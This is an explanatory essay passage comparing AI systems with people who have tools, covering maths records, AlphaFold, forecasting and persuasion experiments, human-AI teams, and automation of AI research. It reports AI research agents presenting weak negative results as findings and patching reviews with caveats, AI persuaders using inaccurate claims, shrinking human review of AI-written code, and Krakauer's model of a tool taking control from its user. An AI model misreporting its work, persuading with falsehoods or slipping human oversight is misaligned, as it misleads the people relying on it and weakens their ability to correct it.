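The clearest case of agents adding to human knowledge comes from EinsteinArena, a website where they publish and discuss solutions to open mathematical problems. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 new records there. One concerns how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size. The answer is 12 in ordinary space but unknown in 11 dimensions, where the best known arrangement had 593 spheres. One agent published an arrangement of 594 in which some spheres overlapped slightly, and another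 reduced the overlaps and rounded the numbers to make it exact. The researchers then had agents extend the method to reach 604.

This process looks much like the history of the kayak's keel, with one contributor improving another's imperfect design, but it also depended on a program that could check every attempt. Without such a check, agents may pass on habits that are no better than the alternatives. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied short-lived agents that wrote to one another on a public wiki. The agents chose names and wording roughly in proportion to how often they could see each option. Copying of this kind preserves conventions, but human culture improves because people also select what works.

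### What people have learned from game programs

Knowledge can also flow back from machines to people. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to judge 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Move quality had changed little for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also tried more new moves, and these tended to be better than before.

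Some of this could be memorisation, since players can study a program's favourite openings. Lisa Schut and colleagues instead tried to teach four chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. They looked for patterns in the program's internal activity that corresponded to particular strategies, and kept those that were unusual in human games and that they could teach to a weaker version of the network. The grandmasters attempted puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. All four improved, but there was no comparison group, so it's unclear how much they would have gained from ordinary practice.

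People can therefore learn from a machine that did not learn from human players. But the grandmasters had to work through examples one at a time, and the best human players still lose to the programs they study.

### Pope's argument about the human leap

Some AI researchers expect machine abilities to leap ahead suddenly, as human abilities did compared with those of other apes. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that the human case gives no reason to expect this. His argument has four steps:

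1. Before cumulative culture, animals learned a great deal in their lives, but nearly all of it died with them.
2. Culture let people keep what earlier generations had learned, so their abilities grew much faster than their brains changed.
3. AI developers already preserve what systems learn in training, and they train new systems on human knowledge.
4. So AI has no similar loss left to repair, and no reason to repeat the human leap.

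Pope thought rapid progress could still happen if AI systems took over AI research or gathered useful data for themselves.

If the second step makes culture the whole explanation, it understates the brain's part, since the chimpanzee Gua grew up in a human family and never learned to speak. The third step is only partly true. Models inherit human writing, but when Liu's agents passed on notes, they lost much of what they had begun to learn. A better way to keep and combine the experience of millions of working copies could therefore still bring a large gain.

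Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, raises the different objection that humanity invented language, mathematics and science without a teacher. Learning from a record of these inventions is much easier than making them. An AI system that could keep making discoveries and building on them without human help would have an ability that training on text does not provide.

*Limits to Learning* asks whether a reader would rather have every research paper from the next fifty years or an IQ of 200. Somebody would have to do the research before those papers could exist, however appealing they are. AI systems have already learned from much of what people have published, so further progress depends increasingly on new discoveries, whether by people or by the systems.

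## How AI systems compare with people who have their tools

AI systems learn from the same books and papers that people use, so much of the difference between them lies in how they process that material. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems, all of which grow with computing power. Three are the ability to copy a system, pool its experience and move it to better hardware, which people can get only by running the machine. The other three are faster input and output, faster internal processing and larger memory. Chollet claimed that people can mostly get such things from tools, but this is true of only some of them.

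Genewein and colleagues treat working memory and memorisation as one advantage. The table separates them because a notebook helps much more with storing facts than with relating them to one another.

| Machine advantage | What people can borrow | What they can hardly borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Files and search engines hold far more than any memory | Knowing what to look for and recognising it |
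| Calculation speed | Nearly all of it, if someone can specify the steps | Speed at tasks nobody can write instructions for |
| Reading and writing speed | Indexes and search engines reduce how much a person has to read | A faster rate of reading or writing |
| Items related at once | Diagrams and equations break some problems into small parts | A grasp of problems that do not break up |

Current language models can take in several books in seconds. A person reading 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours for one book of 100,000 words. A search engine is enough if the answer is in one chapter, but it helps much less if the answer depends on small details scattered across fifty books. A team could divide the reading, but its members would have to tell one another what they had found without knowing which details mattered.

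The advantage AI systems have in relating many items is harder to measure. A language model may process hundreds of thousands of words at once, but it won't necessarily combine one fact in that text with the others. A program with a much narrower job provides clearer evidence.

### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts it from the order of the amino acids, roughly as follows:

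1. The program searches databases for related proteins in other species.
2. It looks for positions in the chain that tend to change together. If a mutation at one position usually comes with a mutation at another, the two probably touch in the folded protein.
3. It estimates how every pair of positions is related, and adjusts the estimates so that any three positions could form a real triangle.
4. It places the atoms in space, then repeats the process to improve the result.

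A chain of 300 amino acids has 44,850 pairs of positions and about 4.5 million sets of three. Biologists already knew the principle in step 2, but Halford's participants had trouble with four variables, and nobody could assess that many relations by eye.

In a 2020 contest to predict protein structures, AlphaFold 2's typical error was about one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best team's typical error was 2.8 ångströms. The rival teams had the same public databases, fast computers and years of experience, and the best of them also used neural networks. So the contest measured AlphaFold 2's lead over other programs, and only indirectly its lead over people.

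People have sometimes done well at predicting protein shapes with simpler tools. In 2011, players of Foldit, an online game in which people adjust a protein on the screen, took about three weeks to produce a model of a viral protein whose shape researchers had failed to work out for more than ten years. That was a single protein, whereas DeepMind and its partners have published AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million.

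### Patterns that nobody can explain

Smith thinks there may be many more patterns like this, which he calls "cloud laws" in Noahpinion. He means regularities that technology can exploit but that are too complex for one person to grasp intuitively or explain to another. He suggests that plasma, turbulent air and perhaps economies follow such laws. If they do, he argues, Chollet is wrong, because people cannot share such patterns.

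Smith's main example is human language, which language models handle well although linguists never wrote down all its rules. But language does not fit his definition, because people do grasp it intuitively, and children learn to speak without being able to state the grammar. Protein folding fits better, since nobody can look at a list of 300 amino acids and sense the protein's shape. His other examples are guesses. Turbulence may be so chaotic that tiny measurement errors ruin any long-range prediction, however good the program.

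A biologist can download AlphaFold and gain its advantage in planning her next experiment without understanding the pattern it has learned, because she needs only the protein's shape. A calculator's user is in a similar position, but people specified every step of the calculator's work and can check a short sum by hand. AlphaFold's designers specified how the program should learn, and training then set about 93 million numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules.

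If Chollet meant only the tools people had before AI, as Smith assumes, AlphaFold is a counterexample to his claim. If he also meant AI, AlphaFold doesn't refute the claim, but he would have to accept that AI can exceed the brain's limits, because AlphaFold can do something no brain can.

People who have a program but don't understand the problem it solves also face limits that understanding might remove. When a mutation stops a protein from folding properly, AlphaFold often still predicts almost the same shape. Someone who understood the forces involved could reason about the mutation's effect. Genewein and colleagues cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's related argument that slow communication benefits people because it forces them to form compact, general ideas. A machine that can handle all the details may never need such ideas and so never form them.

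### Mathematics with the internet allowed

A more direct test of Chollet's claim is to give people their tools and see whether they keep up with AI systems. In *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a contest it held at MIT in 2025. About forty exceptional undergraduates and specialists formed eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems from FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult questions with answers that a computer can check. Teams could search the internet and write programs, but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team.

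The eight teams solved 19 per cent of the 23 problems on average, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22 per cent, a difference of less than one problem. No team solved more than about 26 per cent, but the teams between them solved 35 per cent. Every problem that o4-mini solved was also solved by at least one team.

Neither human figure is quite a fair comparison with the model's. Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it gives people eight attempts and the model one. The average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do, because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. People might also have done much better with more time. Participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while the model took 5 to 20 minutes on each. Epoch AI reported the model's time but not its cost.

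In the contest, people working under time pressure therefore roughly tied with a model that newer models have since surpassed. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led its mathematics benchmarks by September 2026.

### Problems that mathematicians had not solved

Lack of time is a much weaker explanation for people's failure to solve the open problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of problems before his death in 1996. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI on 68 of the 652 that were still open. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website about the problems, chose ones that seemed especially difficult and interesting. Mathematicians had journals, computers, colleagues and, for many of the problems, decades to work on them. But some problems attracted far more effort than others, and nobody knows how many people worked on each.

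Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five AI models. Each had one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and had to write its proof in Lean, a proof assistant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) adds that the models had algebra software and 476,000 mathematics papers but no internet access. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra many more attempts, with larger budgets and changes to its set-up.

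| Attempts by GPT-6 Astra | Problems solved | Cost of each successful attempt | Total cost, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per problem, within the fixed budget | 2 of 68 | $218 and $247 | About $20,000 |
| All attempts | 5 of 68 | $47 to $1,384 | Over $220,000 |

Most of the money was spent on failures. Including them, the machine cost about $10,000 per problem solved within the fixed budget and about $44,000 per problem solved across all attempts. Both figures are still low compared with paying a mathematician for several years.

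Having to use Lean made the task harder for the models than for people, who can publish a proof in ordinary mathematical language. When an OpenAI model solved a different Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, largely because Lean's library did not yet include one of the results the proof relied on. A model could therefore find a proof and still run out of money before finishing the formal version.

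Each success on Bloom's list is impressive because people with tools had not solved the problem, and may have tried. But the list leaves out every problem that mathematicians have solved, so their score on it is zero by design. Astra's score of 3 per cent therefore cannot show whether it is a better mathematician than they are. To compare success rates, researchers would have to give AI systems and mathematicians the same new problems.

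By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved. Epoch AI counts every solution, whether or not AI was involved, and many of these came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. In September, Epoch AI had complained that AI companies disclose little about how they obtain their best results. Without knowing how many attempts were made and what they cost, readers cannot tell how much of the increase from 5 to 17 came from a better model and how much from more spending.

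According to Epoch AI, 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 per cent in April. Future comparisons between AI systems and mathematicians with their usual tools will therefore partly measure AI on both sides, unless the organisers forbid the mathematicians to use it, as they did at MIT.

### Whether forecasters are already near the limit

In some fields, there may be little room to improve on people who have tools. Narayanan and Kapoor defend this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Noahpinion quotes their prediction that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams of humans and especially if they have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

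Their reason is that the events are partly random, so some error is unavoidable. Suppose a candidate really has a 70 per cent chance of winning. A common scoring method counts a win as 1 and a loss as 0, then squares the difference between the result and the forecast, so a lower score is better. Over many such elections, a forecaster who says 70 per cent will average 0.21, which is the best possible average, and one who says 60 per cent will average 0.22.

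The better forecaster's score is only about 5 per cent lower, but she has removed all the error that anyone could remove, so the same improvement can look tiny or complete. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* makes a similar point about sport, where leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep matches hard to predict.

Small differences also take many questions to detect. Over fifty elections like this one, the worse forecaster would come out ahead by luck about one time in five. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

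An AI system won the cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, while people came third and fourth. The people could use more than simple tools, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and support their analysis. But its author, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, considers the cup closer to an exhibition than a strict head-to-head contest. The cup also ranked entrants separately, while Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about teams.

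A separate Metaculus tournament comes closer to their terms by comparing a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasting programs. The spring 2026 round had 297 scored questions. In the results below, a negative score means the programs did worse than the professionals.

| Round | Programs' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
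| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the summer gap between the ten professionals and the ten best programs was far too small to be statistically significant. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the professionals each beat every program.

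The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion about people with outstanding forecasting records. AI systems first matched them on questions generated from data series, where looking up past frequencies helps a lot. By July 2026, one system ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, which more often involve unusual events.

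None of these results shows AI meaningfully outperforming a trained team at geopolitical forecasting, so the prediction has survived so far. The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* says it has either already been falsified or soon will be. "Already" goes too far, but "soon" is plausible, because the programs went from 20 points behind to roughly level in about a year. If they stop improving now, that will support the idea that skilled people were near the limit, whereas a clear lead would show that they were not. The change between spring and summer is too small to indicate which is happening.

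AI forecasters already have a large advantage in speed. Telling the Future estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. According to Hindustan Times, developers can also give a program only the information available before a past event, have it forecast the outcome, and repeat this with different instructions. People cannot practise this way, because they cannot forget how the event turned out.

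### Persuading people in text

Evidence on persuasion shows a clearer advantage for AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 online conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. Participants did not know which they were talking to.

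The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after coaching that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. That experiment also included AI models limited to roughly the debaters' speed and message length.

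| Persuader | Average reply | Average delay | Points less persuasive than unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 words | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 words | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI restricted to human pace | 55 words | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 words | Under 1 second | 0 |

When restricted to human pace, the AI models were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and restricted ones about 12, and across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims changed people's opinions more. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. The models' advantage therefore seems to have come mainly from writing a lot very quickly, which is one advantage people can hardly get from tools.

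The experimenters also disabled copying and pasting, to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, and debaters could not type while waiting for a reply. A debater who could paste from a file of prepared answers could have delivered far more claims. Narayanan and Kapoor had this kind of simple tool in mind, so the debaters were not fully equipped, though they were well prepared. They also worked alone, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was especially about teams.

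In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to an AI model increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser increased it by 6.6 pence. The 18 canvassers, paid £140 an hour, came from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Hackenburg and colleagues did not report a comparable cost for running the AI.

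Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their self-interest, which these experiments do not test. Changing one's mind about a policy does not require that, and giving a few pence to charity is at most a trivial sacrifice. The results do count against the broader idea that skilled people are already close to the limit of persuasion, at least in short text conversations with strangers.

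The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, people who had talked to an AI model about policy kept a shift of only 1.9 points, and the effect of talking to a person was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### Work without quick or clear answers

Most of these comparisons use tasks that are easy to score. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, warns that success in checkable mathematics does not prove a general ability to reason scientifically, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. Answers cannot be checked as quickly in fields such as cancer research and military strategy.

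AI forecasting has a similar gap. Policymakers often want to know what would happen if they acted differently, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. These forecasts are hard to score because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same city. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such "what if" questions around late 2025 and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts at the institute still thought the best human forecasters were ahead of AI.

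The tasks were also short. The policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, the mathematics contest 4.5 hours, and each attempt at an Erdős problem at most three days of working time. A scientist may spend years on one question and abandon several approaches. Reports from AI companies cover some longer and more ambitious projects, but companies choose which successes to publish. Even when a proof assistant confirms that a published proof is correct, readers can't tell how many unpublished attempts failed.

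There is even less evidence about work that has to wait for experiments. Smith expects AI to improve rare-earth refining by analyzing sensor data and suggesting many small changes, some of which will fail. The refinery would still have to try each change on real material. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape in minutes, but a drug designed to fit that protein still needs years of trials in patients.

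## Whether AI is one more tool or takes the tool user's place

A biologist who uses AlphaFold still decides which protein to study and what to do with the predicted shape. Most earlier aids likewise stored information or carried out operations, and left the user to choose the goal and the next step. AI agents take over more of the work, because a user can state a goal in one sentence and let the agent plan and carry out hours of work. If AI chooses the goal as well as the steps, it no longer helps a person get around the limits of their brain, because that brain is no longer involved in the task.

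### Two tests of replacement

One way to tell whether AI has replaced its user is to ask who chooses the steps. Someone who dictates each change to a coding agent still chooses them, but someone who only tells it to make a web page load faster leaves the agent to decide which files to open, what to change and when to stop.

The other test is whether removing the person makes the result worse. This applies "human obsolescence", the definition of superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues rejected, to a single task. The two tests can lead to different conclusions.

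| | Removing the person lowers the result | Removing the person does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| The person chooses the steps | An accountant with a calculator | A doctor who keeps overruling a more accurate program |
| The machine chooses the steps | A programmer who catches a coding agent's mistakes | Someone who watches a chess program play |

AI has fully taken a person's place in a task when it chooses the steps and would do just as well without the person. Checking the second condition requires scoring the results, and a score can leave out good reasons to keep the person. For example, a supervisor who prevents one disaster a year may not improve the score on a hundred test problems.

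### Chess with a computer partner

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. The next year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and both men could consult a computer during the games. Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

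In 2005 an online chess tournament admitted any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had programs. The two amateurs compared their programs' suggestions and decided which positions to examine for longer. Garry Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machines had mattered more than the strength of the players. He also wrote that Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a laptop.

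Teams of people and chess programs seem to have kept an advantage over programs alone for some years. The technology writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 event the teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. Programs have since become so strong that any benefit from a human partner is hard to detect. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, most games between leading players now end in draws. If a program alone would have drawn the same games, the person did not improve the result. People still choose openings and decide where to use computing time, but there is no good recent evidence that this makes the best programs stronger.

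People could still improve a chess program's play for years after the best program had beaten the best human player. Someone who is worse than a machine at a task can still help it do better, at least for a while.

### People with AI against AI alone

Such partnerships have done less well in experiments on other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. An updated analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis. The table gives average differences in standard deviations, and a positive number means people with AI did better.

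| Review | People with AI, compared with people alone | People with AI, compared with whichever was better alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, mostly older kinds of AI | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| 2026, generative AI | +0.53 | −0.35 |

A gain of 0.53 would take an average person to about the 70th percentile of people working alone. A loss of 0.35 would put the average team at only about the 36th percentile of the stronger partner's results. So AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger partner would have done better alone.

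The average hides a large difference in the 2024 results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered the result by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same kind of interface and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
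| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People who could barely tell real hotel reviews from fake ones would have had little basis for judging when the AI was wrong. They directed the work but made it worse, like the doctor who overrules a more accurate program.

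The newer average has some weaknesses. Only 171 of its 1,955 results include AI working alone. The review also excludes work that has not passed peer review, so many of the AI systems were probably out of date. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Choosing the better partner after seeing the scores also favours whichever one was lucky. But Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in both reviews, so an error in the new method is a less likely explanation.

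How people and AI share the work may matter too. In the 2026 review, results were better when the two handled different parts of a task, but the experiments differed in other ways that could explain this. In most of the older experiments, the person and the AI both made the same whole decision, so those experiments mainly tested whether a person can improve on an existing answer.

Some people also work with AI much better than others do. In a pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) compared the forecasts of people using an AI model with prices on Polymarket, a website where people bet money on future events. Most participants either accepted the model's forecast, and so matched it, or used it to confirm their own first guess and did worse than the model alone. A minority questioned the model and reasoned with it, and they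 were at least as accurate as the market. Curiosity and intellectual humility distinguished this group better than cognitive ability did. Ming calls the findings preliminary, but they suggest that removing the average user could improve forecasts, while removing the best users could make them worse.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no benefit from averaging the best human forecasts of new businesses' performance with the best AI model's forecasts. The researchers combined the forecasts after they were made, so the people and the model had no chance to challenge each other's reasoning.

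### Who directs research at AI companies

Research takes far longer than most of these experiments, and much of it is deciding what to do next. The AI company Anthropic has published an index of how much of its own AI research and development its Claude models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the next level, full autonomy, an AI system would identify a problem, solve it and put the solution into use with nobody involved. Anthropic says Claude has not reached that level in any area it measured.

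By this account, Claude chooses most of the steps in about a quarter of the work. But Anthropic calculated the figure itself, from internal messages and documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. The index also doesn't show what would happen without the supervisors.

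OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In more than half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, a person stepped in at least once. This suggests that removing people would lower the success rate, although the agents might have completed some of these tasks without help.

High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. This is weak evidence about who plans the research, because planning takes few words. A one-line instruction to try the smaller data set first could change a week's work and take thousands of lines of code to carry out. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and Fortune (2026) reports that this system would be able to set its own research questions.

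Anthropic has also compared the next steps people chose in research sessions with those its models chose. gentic.news reports that the best model made the better choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. If these comparisons are representative, people are already losing their advantage in choosing steps. But the result depends heavily on which moments Anthropic selected and who judged the choices.

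All these figures come from companies that sell the systems they are measuring. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases like these.

### AI research with nobody directing it

Researchers at Princeton and other institutions ran a more independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent. The agents had six days, $3,000 of computing credit for the AI model and more for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agents had written.

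The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers got clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial data sets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times. These AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They were poor at deciding what to do about the faults, which is part of direction, and a lack of information about those faults does not explain most of the failure.

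A second AI model, working on one of the questions with different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. But two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two members of the team, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, are well known for arguing that AI is a normal technology.

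The original authors had spent months on their questions, so the experiment doesn't show what people could have done in six days. No one tested the same agents with a researcher redirecting them every few hours, which would have directly measured how much a person adds. The results do show that carrying out the steps well was not enough to produce good research. Other tests can miss this because they specify the steps or the goal in advance. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20 per cent of published results in one test in 2024 to nearly all fifteen months later, but they started with the original code and data.

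### More code, but fewer people reading it

Programmers have handed more steps to AI than most researchers have. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging.

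The company nearly reached the target in the tenth month, and by then the AI-written share of pull requests had risen from almost none to about 90 per cent. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain.

Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and people increasingly approved them without comment. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did. Yet developers did not have to undo or repair a larger share of merged changes. The lost human review may not have been catching much, or fewer people may have been looking closely enough to notice mistakes.

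He and colleagues counted changes to code, not finished products. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared the two and found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Some of the extra code may have had little value. Another explanation is Amdahl's law, since testing, design and review take up most of the time once coding is faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

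One way to remove that bottleneck is to review less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined publicly available AI software from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. That gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor produced. For people who seemed to run many agents at once, the share of their pull requests that were reviewed fell below 30 per cent, but it had been only about 50 per cent before such agents existed. These people may always have worked with little supervision, so AI is probably not the only reason for the low rate.

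In software, then, people can stop choosing the steps before anyone has shown that the result would be as good without their input. A company might let this happen because reviewing is slow, even if careful reviewers would still improve the product.

### Why judgment might keep its value

Those who see AI as an ordinary tool expect people to stay in charge of it. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that more and more human work will consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising the results. Andy Clark's view that people naturally build thinking systems out of whatever is available fits this expectation, as do the companies' descriptions of how they work today. But a supervisor who approves everything is in charge only in name. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against keeping someone "ceremonially" involved and calls for explicit coordination between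 people and AI.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, give an economic reason why people's judgment could become more valuable as tools improve. In their simplest model, someone repeatedly looks for ways to improve a piece of work and stops the first time they find none. The expected benefit is

V = γM / (1 − γ)

- V is the expected benefit of all the improvements together.
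- γ is the chance of spotting an opportunity in each round, which they call opportunity judgment.
- M is the net benefit of carrying out one improvement.

If M is 1, a person with a γ of 0.5 can expect a benefit of 1, and a person with a γ of 0.8 can expect 4. A tool that doubles M raises these to 2 and 8, so the gap grows from 3 to 6. The tool makes skill at carrying out improvements less important and skill at spotting them more important.

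Agrawal and colleagues treat knowing what to do in a given situation as a separate skill, payoff judgment. A doctor with a correct diagnosis, for instance, still has to know which treatment to give. A better tool makes this skill more valuable only if it doesn't lead people to cut their own effort too much. Agrawal and colleagues argue that full automation requires someone to specify the judgment in advance. When better tools make judgment more valuable, they could make full automation less attractive.

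This protects people only while they have judgment that the machine lacks. The simple formula keeps γ the same with and without the tool, although the economists recognise that generative AI provides some judgment. To extend the formula to an AI system that also spots opportunities, suppose the person finds one 80 per cent of the time, the AI system finds one 90 per cent of the time, and M is 2.

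| Who looks for opportunities | Chance of finding one | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.80 | 8 |
| The AI system alone | 0.90 | 18 |
| Both, if the person finds nothing the AI system misses | 0.90 | 18 |
| Both, if their misses are unrelated | 0.98 | 98 |

In the last row, the person and the AI system miss together only 2 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.1), so the work continues for many more rounds. A person with worse judgment than the AI system could therefore still add a great deal if the two notice different things. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* gives a reason to doubt that they do, since people and AI systems may rely on the same literature, data and assumptions. The calculation also assumes that nobody wastes time on bad suggestions, which is optimistic given how badly people judged the AI's answers about hotel reviews.

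### Krakauer's exchange of roles

Krakauer reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. The same paper that contains his equations for skill and reliance also describes how a tool could take over direction, leaving the person as its instrument. He divides a task into memory, operations and policy, which correspond closely to storage, operations and direction. His result requires four conditions:

- There is uncertainty about what the goal is.
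- The tool's memory is at least as good as the person's.
- The tool is at least as good at operations.
- The tool is better at policy, which includes both working out the goal and choosing the steps.

If control goes to whichever of the person and the tool is expected to reach the goal sooner, it then goes to the tool. Krakauer argues that the person could not take it back, because the model of the goal and method they would have to learn is far too large for a human mind.

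The first part follows almost directly from the assumptions. A tool that is at least as good as its user at everything, and better at policy, should reach the goal sooner, so it will get control under a rule that gives control to the fastest. But people often assign control for other reasons. A patient may want the final say over an operation even if a surgeon would decide faster, and a company's owners can keep control even though their engineers know far more.

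The claim that people could not take back control is also doubtful. An employer can dismiss an engineer without learning everything the engineer knows, and a hospital can stop using a program that nobody understands. Either decision could do serious harm, so dependence could still make control hard to recover in practice. Krakauer grades the evidence for other parts of his model but lists none for the exchange of roles. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did not meet the fourth condition in open-ended research because they were poor at choosing what to do next.

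### Choosing steps and deciding what is worth wanting

Krakauer's "policy" covers both choosing a goal and choosing how to reach it, but these can be done separately. A satnav selects every turn, for example, while the driver decides whether to visit her mother or go to work. His model measures how quickly someone reaches a goal, so it applies only once there is a goal. Uncertainty in the model is about which of several possible goals is the right one, which treats the right goal as something that already exists and has to be found.

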